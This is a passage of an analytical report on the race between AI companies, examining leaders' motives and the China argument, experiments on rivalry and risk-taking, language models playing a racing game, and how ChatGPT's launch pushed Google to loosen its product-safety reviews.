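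Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade an impartial observer, and that they search their memories and the evidence for support. A chief executive can therefore give a detailed, thoughtful argument and still be biased.

In an experiment reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues showed how early the bias can set in. Pairs of people read the same evidence about a road accident and negotiated over damages as plaintiff and defendant. When they knew their roles before reading the evidence, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. Knowing their side changed how people read the evidence, even though they could earn a bonus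 for correctly predicting what a judge would award.

This suggests asking which beliefs AI leaders held before they had a stake in their companies. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before he founded Anthropic, so the company's interests cannot have created that concern. But he says he has "learned repeatedly" that a careful company has much more influence at the frontier, and he learned this at least partly while running a frontier company, so that belief needs more outside evidence than his concern about the risks.

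Agreement among leaders is weak evidence too. People who reject the replacement argument are less likely to start AI companies, so most founders would believe it even if none of them had deceived themselves. OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than Google, and Anthropic's thought they would be safer than OpenAI, but at most one company can be safer than all its rivals.

Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity, though most of the ones Amodei lists left Anthropic among the leading companies. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its position on safety could bring "political backlash". This suggests that the position could do the company real harm, though a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of that. The recent delay to a training run is a more relevant sacrifice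 because it affects the company's speed.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, proposes a more demanding standard. Writing as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because others would do it less safely. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Amodei partly meets this standard by calling for laws that would limit the speed of AI development. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Outsiders could check that promise if the company said in advance what evidence would change its mind and let someone with no stake in the answer judge whether that evidence existed.

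## The view that the race is an excuse that makes itself true

On the most sceptical account of the race, AI leaders want to be rich or powerful, or to be the first to discover how to build a mind, and would try to build AI even if nobody else did. Saying that someone else will do it anyway lets them go ahead with a clear conscience. But when they tell investors and governments that they are in a race, their rivals hear it too and speed up, so the excuse comes true.

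Musk has come close to admitting the first part. In June 2025, after years of warning about AI, he said it was happening whether he took part or not, so he could be a spectator or a participant, and "I'd rather be a participant". He added that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. He didn't mention a dangerous rival in either remark. But he also said that fear of making the *Terminator* films come true had slowed him down for years, so he isn't a clear example of someone who would have raced regardless.

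### A leader who would race anyway

Game theory can distinguish an excuse from a real trap. In the assurance game described earlier, a company gets 4 if both companies slow down, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it slows down alone. If the company's leader also values building AI for its own sake, both payoffs for racing rise by that value, b.

| Value of building, b | Racing alone | Both race | Both slow | What the leader does |
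|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Slows down if the rival seems likely to |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4 | Races, but would prefer both to slow |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | Races, and prefers a race to a pause |

The middle row is a prisoner's dilemma, and the bottom row is what game theorists call deadlock. Sceptics in effect accuse AI leaders of being in deadlock while claiming to be in a prisoner's dilemma. The leader in either row races whatever the rival does. But a rule that made everyone slow down would leave the leader in the middle row better off by 0.5 and the leader in the bottom row worse off by 1.

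### How talk of a race can start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the risks of calling AI development a race, as well as those of an actual race, early in the debate, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely. They thought the talk of a race had some basis, since research groups were already competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced ambitious goals.

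Talk alone could start a race. Suppose two companies are in the assurance game and each sees a 75% chance that the other will slow down. Slowing is worth 3 on average and racing 2.75, so both slow down. The first company then tells investors that it is in a race, because that helps to raise money, but doesn't change its plans. The second company hears this and lowers its estimate to 50%. Slowing is now worth 2 to it and racing 2.5, so it races. The first company sees this and races too, since slowing alone would be worth 0. Its false claim has now become true, and each company gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had slowed down.

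Talk can have the same effect without reducing trust, by making defeat look worse. If the second company becomes convinced that a loser could never recover, it might rate slowing alone at −2 instead of 0. Even if it still sees a 75% chance that the first company will slow, slowing is then worth 2.5, less than the 2.75 from racing. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* describes a version of this between countries. American companies aim their warnings at Washington, but Chinese leaders can hear them too, and may decide that they can't risk being left behind either.

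The sceptical view holds both that leaders use the race as an excuse for what they would do anyway and that talk of a race creates one. These claims don't fit together perfectly, because talk can only create a race among leaders who would otherwise have held back. The view is most plausible if a few eager leaders alarm more reluctant ones.

There is little direct evidence that talk has this effect. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives one example from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, held just as the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it suggests that race talk can also weaken supporters of restraint on the other side. Talk probably matters less between AI companies,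 which see one another's new models every few weeks.

### Brockman's journal and his $30 billion

Brockman's private journal is the best evidence that money was a motive. In September 2017, while the founders were arguing over a for-profit company, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics". In November he added that it "would be nice to be making the billions", according to Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*.

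Brockman testified at the trial in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, Newsday (2026) reported. The stake is about 3.5% of OpenAI, which was valued at $852 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Brockman whether it took $30 billion, rather than $1 billion, to get him out of bed in the morning. Molo also asked why he hadn't given most of the stake to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

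Brockman replied that when he received the stake in 2018, nothing suggested that OpenAI would ever succeed financially (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also said that he had not voted on the award and that money was secondary to the work (Daily Tribune, 2026).

He is right that the stake's value in 2026 can't explain what he did in 2018, when he had no way of knowing what it would be worth. The journal is better evidence, because he wrote it at the time and for himself. It shows that he wanted to be very rich and that this affected how he saw the choice. But in the same entry he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and elsewhere he asked whether the founders wanted to be the people who brought Musk "to control of the AGI". Fear of Musk and hope of wealth both gave him reason to want a company without Musk, so the journal can't show which mattered more.

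The stake is better evidence of Brockman's incentives now. A pause that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost him about $3 billion. But Altman has said publicly that he owns no stake in OpenAI, according to Quartz (2026), so the value of its shares is a poor explanation for his decisions.

Share offerings raise the same question for whole companies. The Information reported that in March 2026 SpaceX, which owns xAI, was preparing to raise $75 billion at a valuation above $1 trillion. According to Semafor, the verdict against Musk cleared the way for OpenAI to sell shares to the public too. Anthropic's shares began trading in November. A company about to sell shares has a reason to release impressive models and talk about winning. But these companies also need the money to pay for computing power, so the offerings reflect structural incentives as much as greed.

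### Power and discovery

Most of the evidence that AI leaders want power comes from their opponents. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI's side also cited Musk's later $97.4 billion bid for its assets as a sign that he cared about control and competition, not just charity.

Hassabis told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that power did not interest him "in and of itself". In its review of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), The Wire contrasts this with how Hassabis quietly forced out his cofounder Mustafa Suleyman, using a misconduct investigation as cover. Suleyman's account of his departure is very different from Mallaby's. In any case, wanting to run one's own company is common among founders and doesn't show that someone would race without a rival.

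Mallaby also recounts a conversation at the Royal Society in London between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped pioneer the methods behind modern AI. Hinton said he expected people to turn AI into a weapon against the public. When Bostrom asked why he was building it anyway, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "simply too sweet".

This is more believable than most leaders' accounts of their motives because it doesn't flatter the speaker. But Hinton was talking as a scientist, and curiosity is a better explanation for why people do research than for why companies hurry. A purely curious person could work slowly or enjoy reading about a rival's discovery, while someone who wants to make the discovery first would race as hard as someone who is afraid.

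### Why builders carry on

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they try to explain why people who acknowledge the danger still build such AI. Their first, cynical answer is that an OpenAI researcher may think the company, or Google, will destroy the world with or without their help. By joining, the researcher gets a large salary and perhaps a share of the power if things turn out well.

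They think this is part of the story but not the largest part, and warn that simple game-theoretic explanations often oversimplify "real human psychology". They put more weight on ordinary human failings, such as getting used to risk. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, so even his lower figure is 10,000 times theirs. Founders also tend to be optimists, and the people who took the danger most seriously didn't start AI companies.

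Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some leaders never felt the danger they described. In 2015 Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. To Yudkowsky and Soares, that doesn't sound like someone imagining the deaths of friends and family. If they are right, such leaders aren't weighing catastrophe against money, and they leave out of the payoffs described earlier the harm that could have turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

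Yudkowsky and Soares say they spoke to many of the founders before the companies existed, but they present much of this as guesswork. They are also campaigning to stop the technology, and may be inclined to see its builders as deluded.

### The China argument

Altman's original argument for founding OpenAI, in 2015, was about Google, not China. The companies began citing China in 2017, after its government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money because China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One of the officials later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Altman had also used the Manhattan Project comparison in 2015, to describe the project he was proposing to Musk.

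Companies and their backers have since used China to argue for and against many policies.

| Year | Who | What they used China to argue for or against |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Zuckerberg | Against restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | Amodei | For limiting rival countries' access to advanced chips |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Against SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests before release |
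| 2025 | OpenAI | For faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | A group funded by Meta | Against a patchwork of state AI laws |
| 2025 | A political fund started by Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz | For candidates who support the industry's agenda |

The chipmaker Nvidia uses competition with China to argue against limiting chip sales, while Anthropic, which would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, uses it to argue for limits. The two companies may sincerely disagree about how to stay ahead of China, but each one's analysis deserves less trust because it matches the company's business interests.

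Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree, partly on the basis of his work, that China doesn't obviously behave as if it were in such a race. They think some promoters of the story believe it, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage claiming that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

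Chinese policy provides some evidence for this view. According to Transformer, whose article draws on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, China's main AI plan is about using AI across the economy and doesn't mention AGI. The government has also made no concerted move to pool computing power, which a national AGI project would need. But the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have said they want to build AGI, and in July 2026 a Moonshot model was only three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' index. American executives can therefore have good reason to worry about Chinese companies even if they are wrong about the Chinese government.

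Even if China were racing, it wouldn't follow that the United States should. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing assumes superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the same assumption implies a race would be extremely dangerous.

Not everyone who fears China uses that fear as a reason to go faster. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 and warned in the same essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Trump argued that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing accused the companies of fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

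### Telling an excuse from a fear

Leaders sounded alarmed about their rivals in private too, which is strong evidence that they didn't simply invent the race as a public excuse. The founders' emails are full of alarm about Google, and in February 2023 Musk texted Altman that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Musk also sent his colleagues an article about China's AI plans in 2017, when he had nothing to sell them. But people can fear a rival and still be doing what they would have done anyway.

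Leaders who fear their rivals should try hard to find out whether a rival is really ahead, and should ease off if it isn't. Leaders who use the race as an excuse have no reason to check, and will name another rival when the first one falls behind. The shift from Google to China fits the excuse view, but real fear would lead to the same shift if new rivals kept appearing.

Frightened leaders should also welcome a rule that reliably binds every rival, while leaders in deadlock would praise such rules in general and oppose them in practice. The fight over SB 1047 doesn't settle which kind of leader runs these companies. A California law can't bind a company in Beijing, so even a frightened leader could have opposed it. A treaty that included China would be a much better test.

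Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone who truly dreaded both a Chinese victory and a race would at least bring up a treaty. Some leaders have proposed something close to one. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested an international agency for superintelligence in 2023, and Hassabis has long wanted an international body to oversee the last steps to AGI. But leaders risk little by making such proposals while no government is about to accept them, so even a leader who preferred a race to a treaty could have made them.

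## Does falling behind make people take more risks?

Brockman testified that in 2018 Musk refused to work on safety because catching up with Google mattered most, but this is one person's recollection and it is disputed. If falling behind makes people careless in general, it should also do so among strangers, and experimenters can test this by setting up races.

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment that most resembles the AI race, and reported it in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Han had also worked on the evolutionary model in which unsafe habits spread by imitation, but in this experiment people made the choices.

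### A race between strangers for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. A computer paired them anonymously, and each player represented a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The instructions didn't mention AI. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move, which took their company forward 1 step, and an Unsafe move, which took it forward 1.5. They then saw what the other had done and how far each had got. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that every round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players couldn't plan their moves around a known final round.

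Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe moves, up to a cap of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a winner who played Unsafe half the time under the 60% cap had a 30% chance of a setback.

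Players also earned a small number of points each round. Against a Safe rival, an Unsafe move earned 2.4 points and a Safe move earned 1. Against an Unsafe rival, an Unsafe move earned 2 and a Safe move earned 0.6. The gain from playing Unsafe was 1.4 points either way, so the "greed" and "fear" payoffs within a round were identical, and the experiment can't show which of them motivated people.

Over a whole race, the danger of a setback changes how the moves compare. The table, calculated from the rules of the game, gives a player's average earnings in points if both players stick to one kind of move throughout.

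| Cap on the risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Only the player Unsafe | Only the player Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

Under the 10% cap, Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players get slightly more than two Safe ones. Under the higher caps, this is an assurance game, meaning Safe is the better choice if the rival is likely enough to choose it too. The rival must be at least 68% likely to choose Safe under the 60% cap, but only 3% likely under the 90% cap.

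Players could also be tempted to mix Safe and Unsafe moves, which the table doesn't show. Against a rival who always played Safe, one Unsafe move was enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race, that move raised a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99, even under the 90% cap, because it carried only a 10% risk.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs and the 2,888 decisions they made from the second round on. They played Unsafe 64% of the time under the 10% cap and 56% under both the 60% and 90% caps.

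Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that players would be more careful under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and that a player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would predict Unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% group later, and only that group differed clearly from the others. If players had been weighing the danger against their distrust of the rival, as in the table, they should have been far more careful under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap.

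The findings in the paper's title and summary come from exploratory analyses, in which researchers look for patterns after running the planned tests. Patterns found this way are more likely to be flukes, so it matters how well they hold up when the analysis changes.

The evidence that players copy their rivals is fairly good. After playing Safe, players had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe (the coefficients are 0.607 and 0.640 in two versions of the analysis). For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either move, that would raise the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 65%. The result also fits earlier research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which many people copy the other player's last move.

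The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. When the analysis controls for each player's opening move, the coefficient on being a step ahead is −0.296, so players who were ahead were less likely to play Unsafe. The p-value is 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. Without that control, the coefficient is −0.238 and the p-value rises to 0.113.

Both coefficients also apply only when each player's last move was Safe. If the player's own last move was Unsafe, the −0.296 coefficient rises by 0.466 to 0.170. The next table shows how each step ahead changes the odds of an Unsafe move, calculated from the published coefficients.

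| Last round | Opening move included | Opening move left out |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% | −21% |
| Only the rival Unsafe | −8% | −4% |
| Only the player Unsafe | +19% | +23% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% | +28% |

After their own Unsafe moves, players who were ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again than players who were behind. If falling behind made people reckless, every row should be negative. Simpler versions of the analysis that give one figure for all four situations also put the effect of being ahead slightly above zero, though not significantly.

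The game's rules make it hard to tell how falling behind affected players' choices. A player could get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than the rival, so the leaders included many people who were inclined to play Unsafe anyway. That could hide a real effect of falling behind. But players who were far behind also had a reason other than fear to play Unsafe. They were going to lose, losers couldn't suffer a setback, and each Unsafe move still earned 1.4 points more.

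The evidence that players copy a rival's last move is stronger than the evidence that falling behind makes them take more risks, but neither effect is certain. In the regression that the researchers planned in advance, which allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more often than others, the coefficient on the rival's last move drops to 0.282 (p = 0.057), and position has a p-value of 0.064. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both people liked to play Unsafe from the start. Even real copying might be retaliation, or a calculation that a Safe player can't beat an Unsafe one.

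Every player in the experiment had a rival, so there was no comparison group of people developing the technology alone. The results therefore can't show that competition made anyone less careful.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. They also reran the analysis of the human data and got almost exactly the same coefficients, such as 0.606 instead of 0.607 for the rival's last move. This shows that the original calculations were right, but a replication would need new players, and no independent team appears to have run one.

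Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were at 22% and 33%. Another small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, played Unsafe 54% of the time, so these figures are not a reliable sign of how careful each company is.

Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk, rather than avoided it, raised its rate of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among the human volunteers, measured appetite for risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (−0.015).

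Describing a bold executive in the prompt even reversed the effect of falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. With the bold executive in the prompt, it played Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues think the reversal probably happened because frequent Unsafe moves put a player in the lead, which was also the problem with the human data.

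The models may not always have understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. A model playing this game also has no money or reputation to lose and no history with its opponent. It is continuing a story about a company, so its moves are little help in predicting what the head of a real one would do.

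### Position in sport and patent races

Research on tournaments gives a better reason to expect people who are behind to take risks. In their review of earlier experiments, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often gamble more when they are unlikely to win and when the winner takes most of the prize, although the results vary with the rules and with who is competing. If only first place wins a prize and playing safe means certain defeat, even a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of success is worth taking.

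Professional American football teams, which play for high stakes, take more risks when they are losing. A team has four attempts to move the ball ten yards. On the last one, it usually kicks the ball away or tries for a field goal, but it can gamble on making the distance. If it fails, the opponent gets the ball in a better position. To, Kilduff and colleagues (2018), in *Going for It on Fourth Down*, analysed 35,870 of these decisions from 2002 to 2010. Teams gambled 12% of the time, and more often when they were behind, even after the researchers controlled for the time left, the position of the ball and the quality of the teams.

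These coaches are experts with assistants, and their jobs depend on results, so they resemble executives more than volunteers playing for £2 do. But fear isn't needed to explain their behaviour. A team that is losing in the last minutes will probably lose if it kicks the ball away, so even a calm coach would gamble.

Companies that fall behind can also respond by working harder without taking more risks. Economists study this with patent races, in which players pay for research and the first to finish wins. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a well-known theory of such races and found only limited support for it. Leaders didn't invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and followers didn't drop out as predicted when the gap widened.

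In the AI-race experiment, players reached their positions through their own choices. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, came closer to isolating the effect of position because they assigned players to start ahead, behind or level. Players who were level put in the most effort and followers the least, with leaders in between. Players who started behind were also less likely to win.

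Followers try harder than leaders in some other contests, such as those where one lucky discovery can put them in front. Their effort seems to depend on whether they can realistically catch up, as in Zhang and colleagues' model of the AI market.

If frontier AI companies behave like the players in the patent race, the narrow gaps between them should make all of them work hard, including the leader. A company that dropped far behind might give up before it became reckless. But working harder doesn't necessarily mean taking more risks. A company can spend more on research without cutting its safety tests, and the patent races didn't include safety tests.

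### When the opponent is a rival

All these experiments treat opponents as interchangeable except for their scores. In the psychological view of the AI race, it matters who the opponents are. Research on rivalry supports this more clearly than the AI-race experiment supports a role for fear of falling behind.

In *Whatever It Takes to Win*, Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016) distinguish rivalry from ordinary competition. Rivals have a history with each other, and losing to a rival hurts more than the loss of the prize alone would. People tend to become rivals when they are similar, compete repeatedly and are evenly matched. Altman, Musk and Amodei, former colleagues who now run competing companies, fit this description well.

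Kilduff and colleagues first looked at 2,788 matches in Italy's top football league. Referees gave out an average of 6.03 yellow cards when two teams from the same city met and 4.25 in other matches. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for league position, attendance and how strict the referee was. Referees might be quicker to punish players in a heated local match, so the researchers followed up with three experiments.

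In one study, students at Ohio State University could earn an extra 40 cents by lying to a student from another university. Of the 24 who thought the other student was from the University of Michigan, their traditional rival, 12 lied, compared with five of the 41 who thought the student was from Berkeley or Virginia. The groups were small, but the difference was large and remained when the researchers allowed for how much the students disliked the other university.

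In another study, 101 adults played car dealers selling a piece of equipment. Some read that the buyer was an old and evenly matched rival, and others read that they had no history with the buyer. After the researchers excluded people who suspected a trick, 56% of those facing a rival misled the buyer about a competing offer, compared with 33% of those who weren't. Both groups had the same financial incentive.

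In the last experiment, 243 adults imagined making the same sale to someone they knew. Of those who pictured a personal rival, 47% used deception, compared with 25% of those who pictured a competitor who wasn't a rival and 19% of those who pictured an acquaintance. The difference between the last two groups was small enough to be chance. On this measure, rivalry increased deception much more than competition alone did.

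Rivalry also increases risk-taking, though perhaps not by much among professionals. To and colleagues found that football teams gambled on the last attempt 13.0% of the time against a historic rival and 12.1% against other opponents. After a touchdown, they tried the riskier way of adding points 6.7% of the time against a rival and 4.9% otherwise. These differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how much risk-taking varied between teams and seasons. Gambling on the last attempt was correlated far more strongly with the score (−0.20) than with rivalry (0.01).

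The effect was larger in their laboratory experiment, where 137 University of Arizona students turned over cards to earn points, knowing that two of the 32 cards would wipe out everything they had won in that round. They turned over about 20 cards a round when their opponent wore a hat from Arizona State, their main rival, and 17 when the hat was from Colorado. The students played before their opponents, so the opponent's identity affected how much risk they took even though nobody was behind.

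Insults can have a similar effect. Yip et al. (2018) found in six studies that trash talk increased feelings of rivalry. Its targets tried harder, wanted to see their opponent lose and were more likely to cheat, but they did worse at creative tasks. AI leaders who mock one another in public may be provoking the behaviour they complain about.

But rivalry doesn't always make people behave worse. Mo and Andiappan argue that earlier studies ignored the other relationships around a rivalry, such as those with colleagues. Their experiment and three surveys suggest that these relationships can lead people to cheat less at work. The founders of rival AI companies have lost many of the ties that might restrain them, such as Musk's friendship with Page.

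### Fear or the wish to win

People can treat a rival more ruthlessly without being more afraid. In the study of imagined sales, Kilduff and colleagues asked participants how "frightening", "threatening" and "fearful" the negotiation seemed. People facing rivals didn't score significantly higher than people facing other competitors. But they said that their self-worth and status depended more on the result, and that they cared more about beating the other person. Statistically, the wish to outperform accounted for much of the extra deception, while feelings of threat didn't.

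The card game supports the same conclusion. Facing a rival made the students focus more on what they could gain but didn't change how much they focused on avoiding losses. Their hearts also beat faster, which could be a sign of fear or excitement.

Fear may even make people more careful. To and colleagues cite research by Lerner and Keltner in which fear made people avoid risks and anger made them take more. If that applies to AI leaders, a frightened leader might add safeguards and an angry one might cut them. Musk's messages about DeepMind contain both emotions, so they don't show which one influenced his decisions.

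These studies have two weaknesses as tests of fear. Both asked about feelings only after people had made their choices, so participants may have been explaining those choices to themselves. People may also be unwilling to admit they were afraid, and Kilduff and colleagues acknowledge that physical measurements would be a better guide.

More importantly, none of the participants had reason to think that their rival's victory would harm the world, which is what Musk said he feared about DeepMind. An Ohio State student may hate losing to Michigan without believing that a Michigan win would do such harm. These experiments therefore test wounded pride much better than enmity in the sense used in race models.

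A small change to the rules of the AI-race game could separate fear from greed. Players who stayed Safe while their rival played Unsafe would be compensated for the lost prize. If people play Unsafe because they are afraid of being the only careful one, compensation should make them play Safe much more often. If they mainly want to win, they should play Unsafe as often as before.

### From volunteers to executives

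Higher stakes don't necessarily make people more rational. To and colleagues cite research showing that even very experienced people with a lot to lose are swayed by whether a choice looks like a gain or a loss. Their own results suggest that professional coaches respond to rivalry too, but the effect was under two percentage points among coaches, whose teams prepare carefully, and much larger among students playing for an extra dollar. Boards, advisers and written procedures may dampen a chief executive's reactions in the same way, if the executive heeds them.

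The volunteers in the AI-race experiment were also unlike AI executives. They hadn't spent years competing to lead a company, and 44% of them came from South Africa, which has no frontier developer. Studies of real companies offer better evidence on the separate question of whether chief executives' personalities affect what their companies do.

The most serious difference between the experiment and the AI race is who could be hurt. In the experiment, an Unsafe player risked only their own winnings, and only if they won. An AI accident could hurt customers, the public and rival companies, including careful ones. The danger to others would make some people more careful, but it might make some less careful, because most of the harm would fall on someone else.

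AI leaders also know less about one another than the players did. After every round, each player saw whether the rival had been Safe or Unsafe. OpenAI can see when Anthropic releases a model but not how many tests it skipped, if any. An executive who wants to match a rival's caution therefore has to guess at it, and one who distrusts the rival may respond to shortcuts the rival never took.

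## Do companies change course when a rival moves?

Outsiders cannot see a frontier developer's plans, so showing that a rival's move changed them requires inside information. Most of it comes from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously, and some comes from internal documents and the companies' published rules.

### ChatGPT and a false rumour

In autumn 2022, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4, its most capable model so far, early the next year. In mid-November, its executives told staff to release a chatbot built on an older model within two weeks. Kevin Roose described this in a *New York Times* column, which Picciano (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*. According to Roose's sources, some executives worried a rival would upstage them by releasing a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. They also thought feedback on the older model would help them improve GPT-4.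 ChatGPT came out on November 30, thirteen days after the order.

The rival may have been Anthropic, which had built a similar chatbot. According to *Book review*, a summary of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, OpenAI hurried because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its chatbot. For the biography, *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby (2026) drew on Hassabis and on Sutskever, who was at OpenAI at the time. But the book appeared more than three years after the launch, and Roose's column doesn't name the rival, so the rumour is less well established than the general worry about competitors.

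In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), employees who worked on ChatGPT gave a more flattering reason for its early release. They said Altman and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who had the deciding vote, thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. The employees recalled a debate about whether to wait for GPT-4 or at least for something more polished, especially after Meta had withdrawn its Galactica model for generating false research.

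Both accounts may be true, but a new worry about a rival explains the mid-November change of plan better than a belief in early release, which Schulman and Altman presumably already held in October.

OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to be a hit. Only about one in ten of the friends and relatives who tried the prototype used it every day, and most guesses in a staff poll were between 10,000 and 50,000 users. Brockman later told *Forbes* that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The executives who feared being upstaged were trying to protect the launch of GPT-4, and probably few of them expected to start a boom.

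It is hard to say whether the hurry made ChatGPT less safe. Much of the system already existed, but nobody had tested it for security weaknesses, so the team spent much of the two weeks on red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). Many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch, according to an *Atlantic* article that Willison (2023) quotes. But the model was too weak to do arithmetic reliably, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have hurried the more powerful GPT-4, which came out the following March as planned.

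If the story about the rumour is right, OpenAI was reacting to something that wasn't going to happen. In that case, an assurance game went wrong because OpenAI mistakenly believed that Anthropic wasn't holding back. OpenAI's launch then gave everyone else a real reason to hurry.

### Google's "code red"

Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had let only a few people use it. Four weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google research leader, told AP that giving the public such tools "without any controls" would not be responsible (Fortune, 2023). Two weeks after the launch, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, reportedly still argued that the company should act "more conservatively than a small startup" because a bad product could damage its reputation (TechYes, 2022).

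Before the end of December, Google's management had declared a "code red". Grant and Metz, who obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported in *The New York Times* that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups. Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety (which deals with harmful content) and other departments to build and release AI products in time for a conference in May.

A second *Times* report, based partly on company slides, gave more detail in January. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year, according to Deccan Herald's version, *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. Google would prioritize accuracy and safety in a chatbot version of its search engine. For other products it set "a lower bar" and would try to curb hateful or dangerous output rather than prevent it. Khaleej Times printed a further passage about a "Green Lane", through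 which Google pushed its ethics reviewers to approve AI products faster. Google would also "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take.

The slides are the best evidence that a rival's launch led a company to lower its safety standards, because they are the company's own description of the change. However, they only show what Google intended to do, and it didn't release its chatbot, Bard, until March 2023. An unnamed former employee told Fox Business (*Former Google employee*) that reviewers had judged Bard unsafe and that a manager edited their answers before passing them to the leadership. If true, this would be much stronger evidence than the slides, but it is one person's claim.

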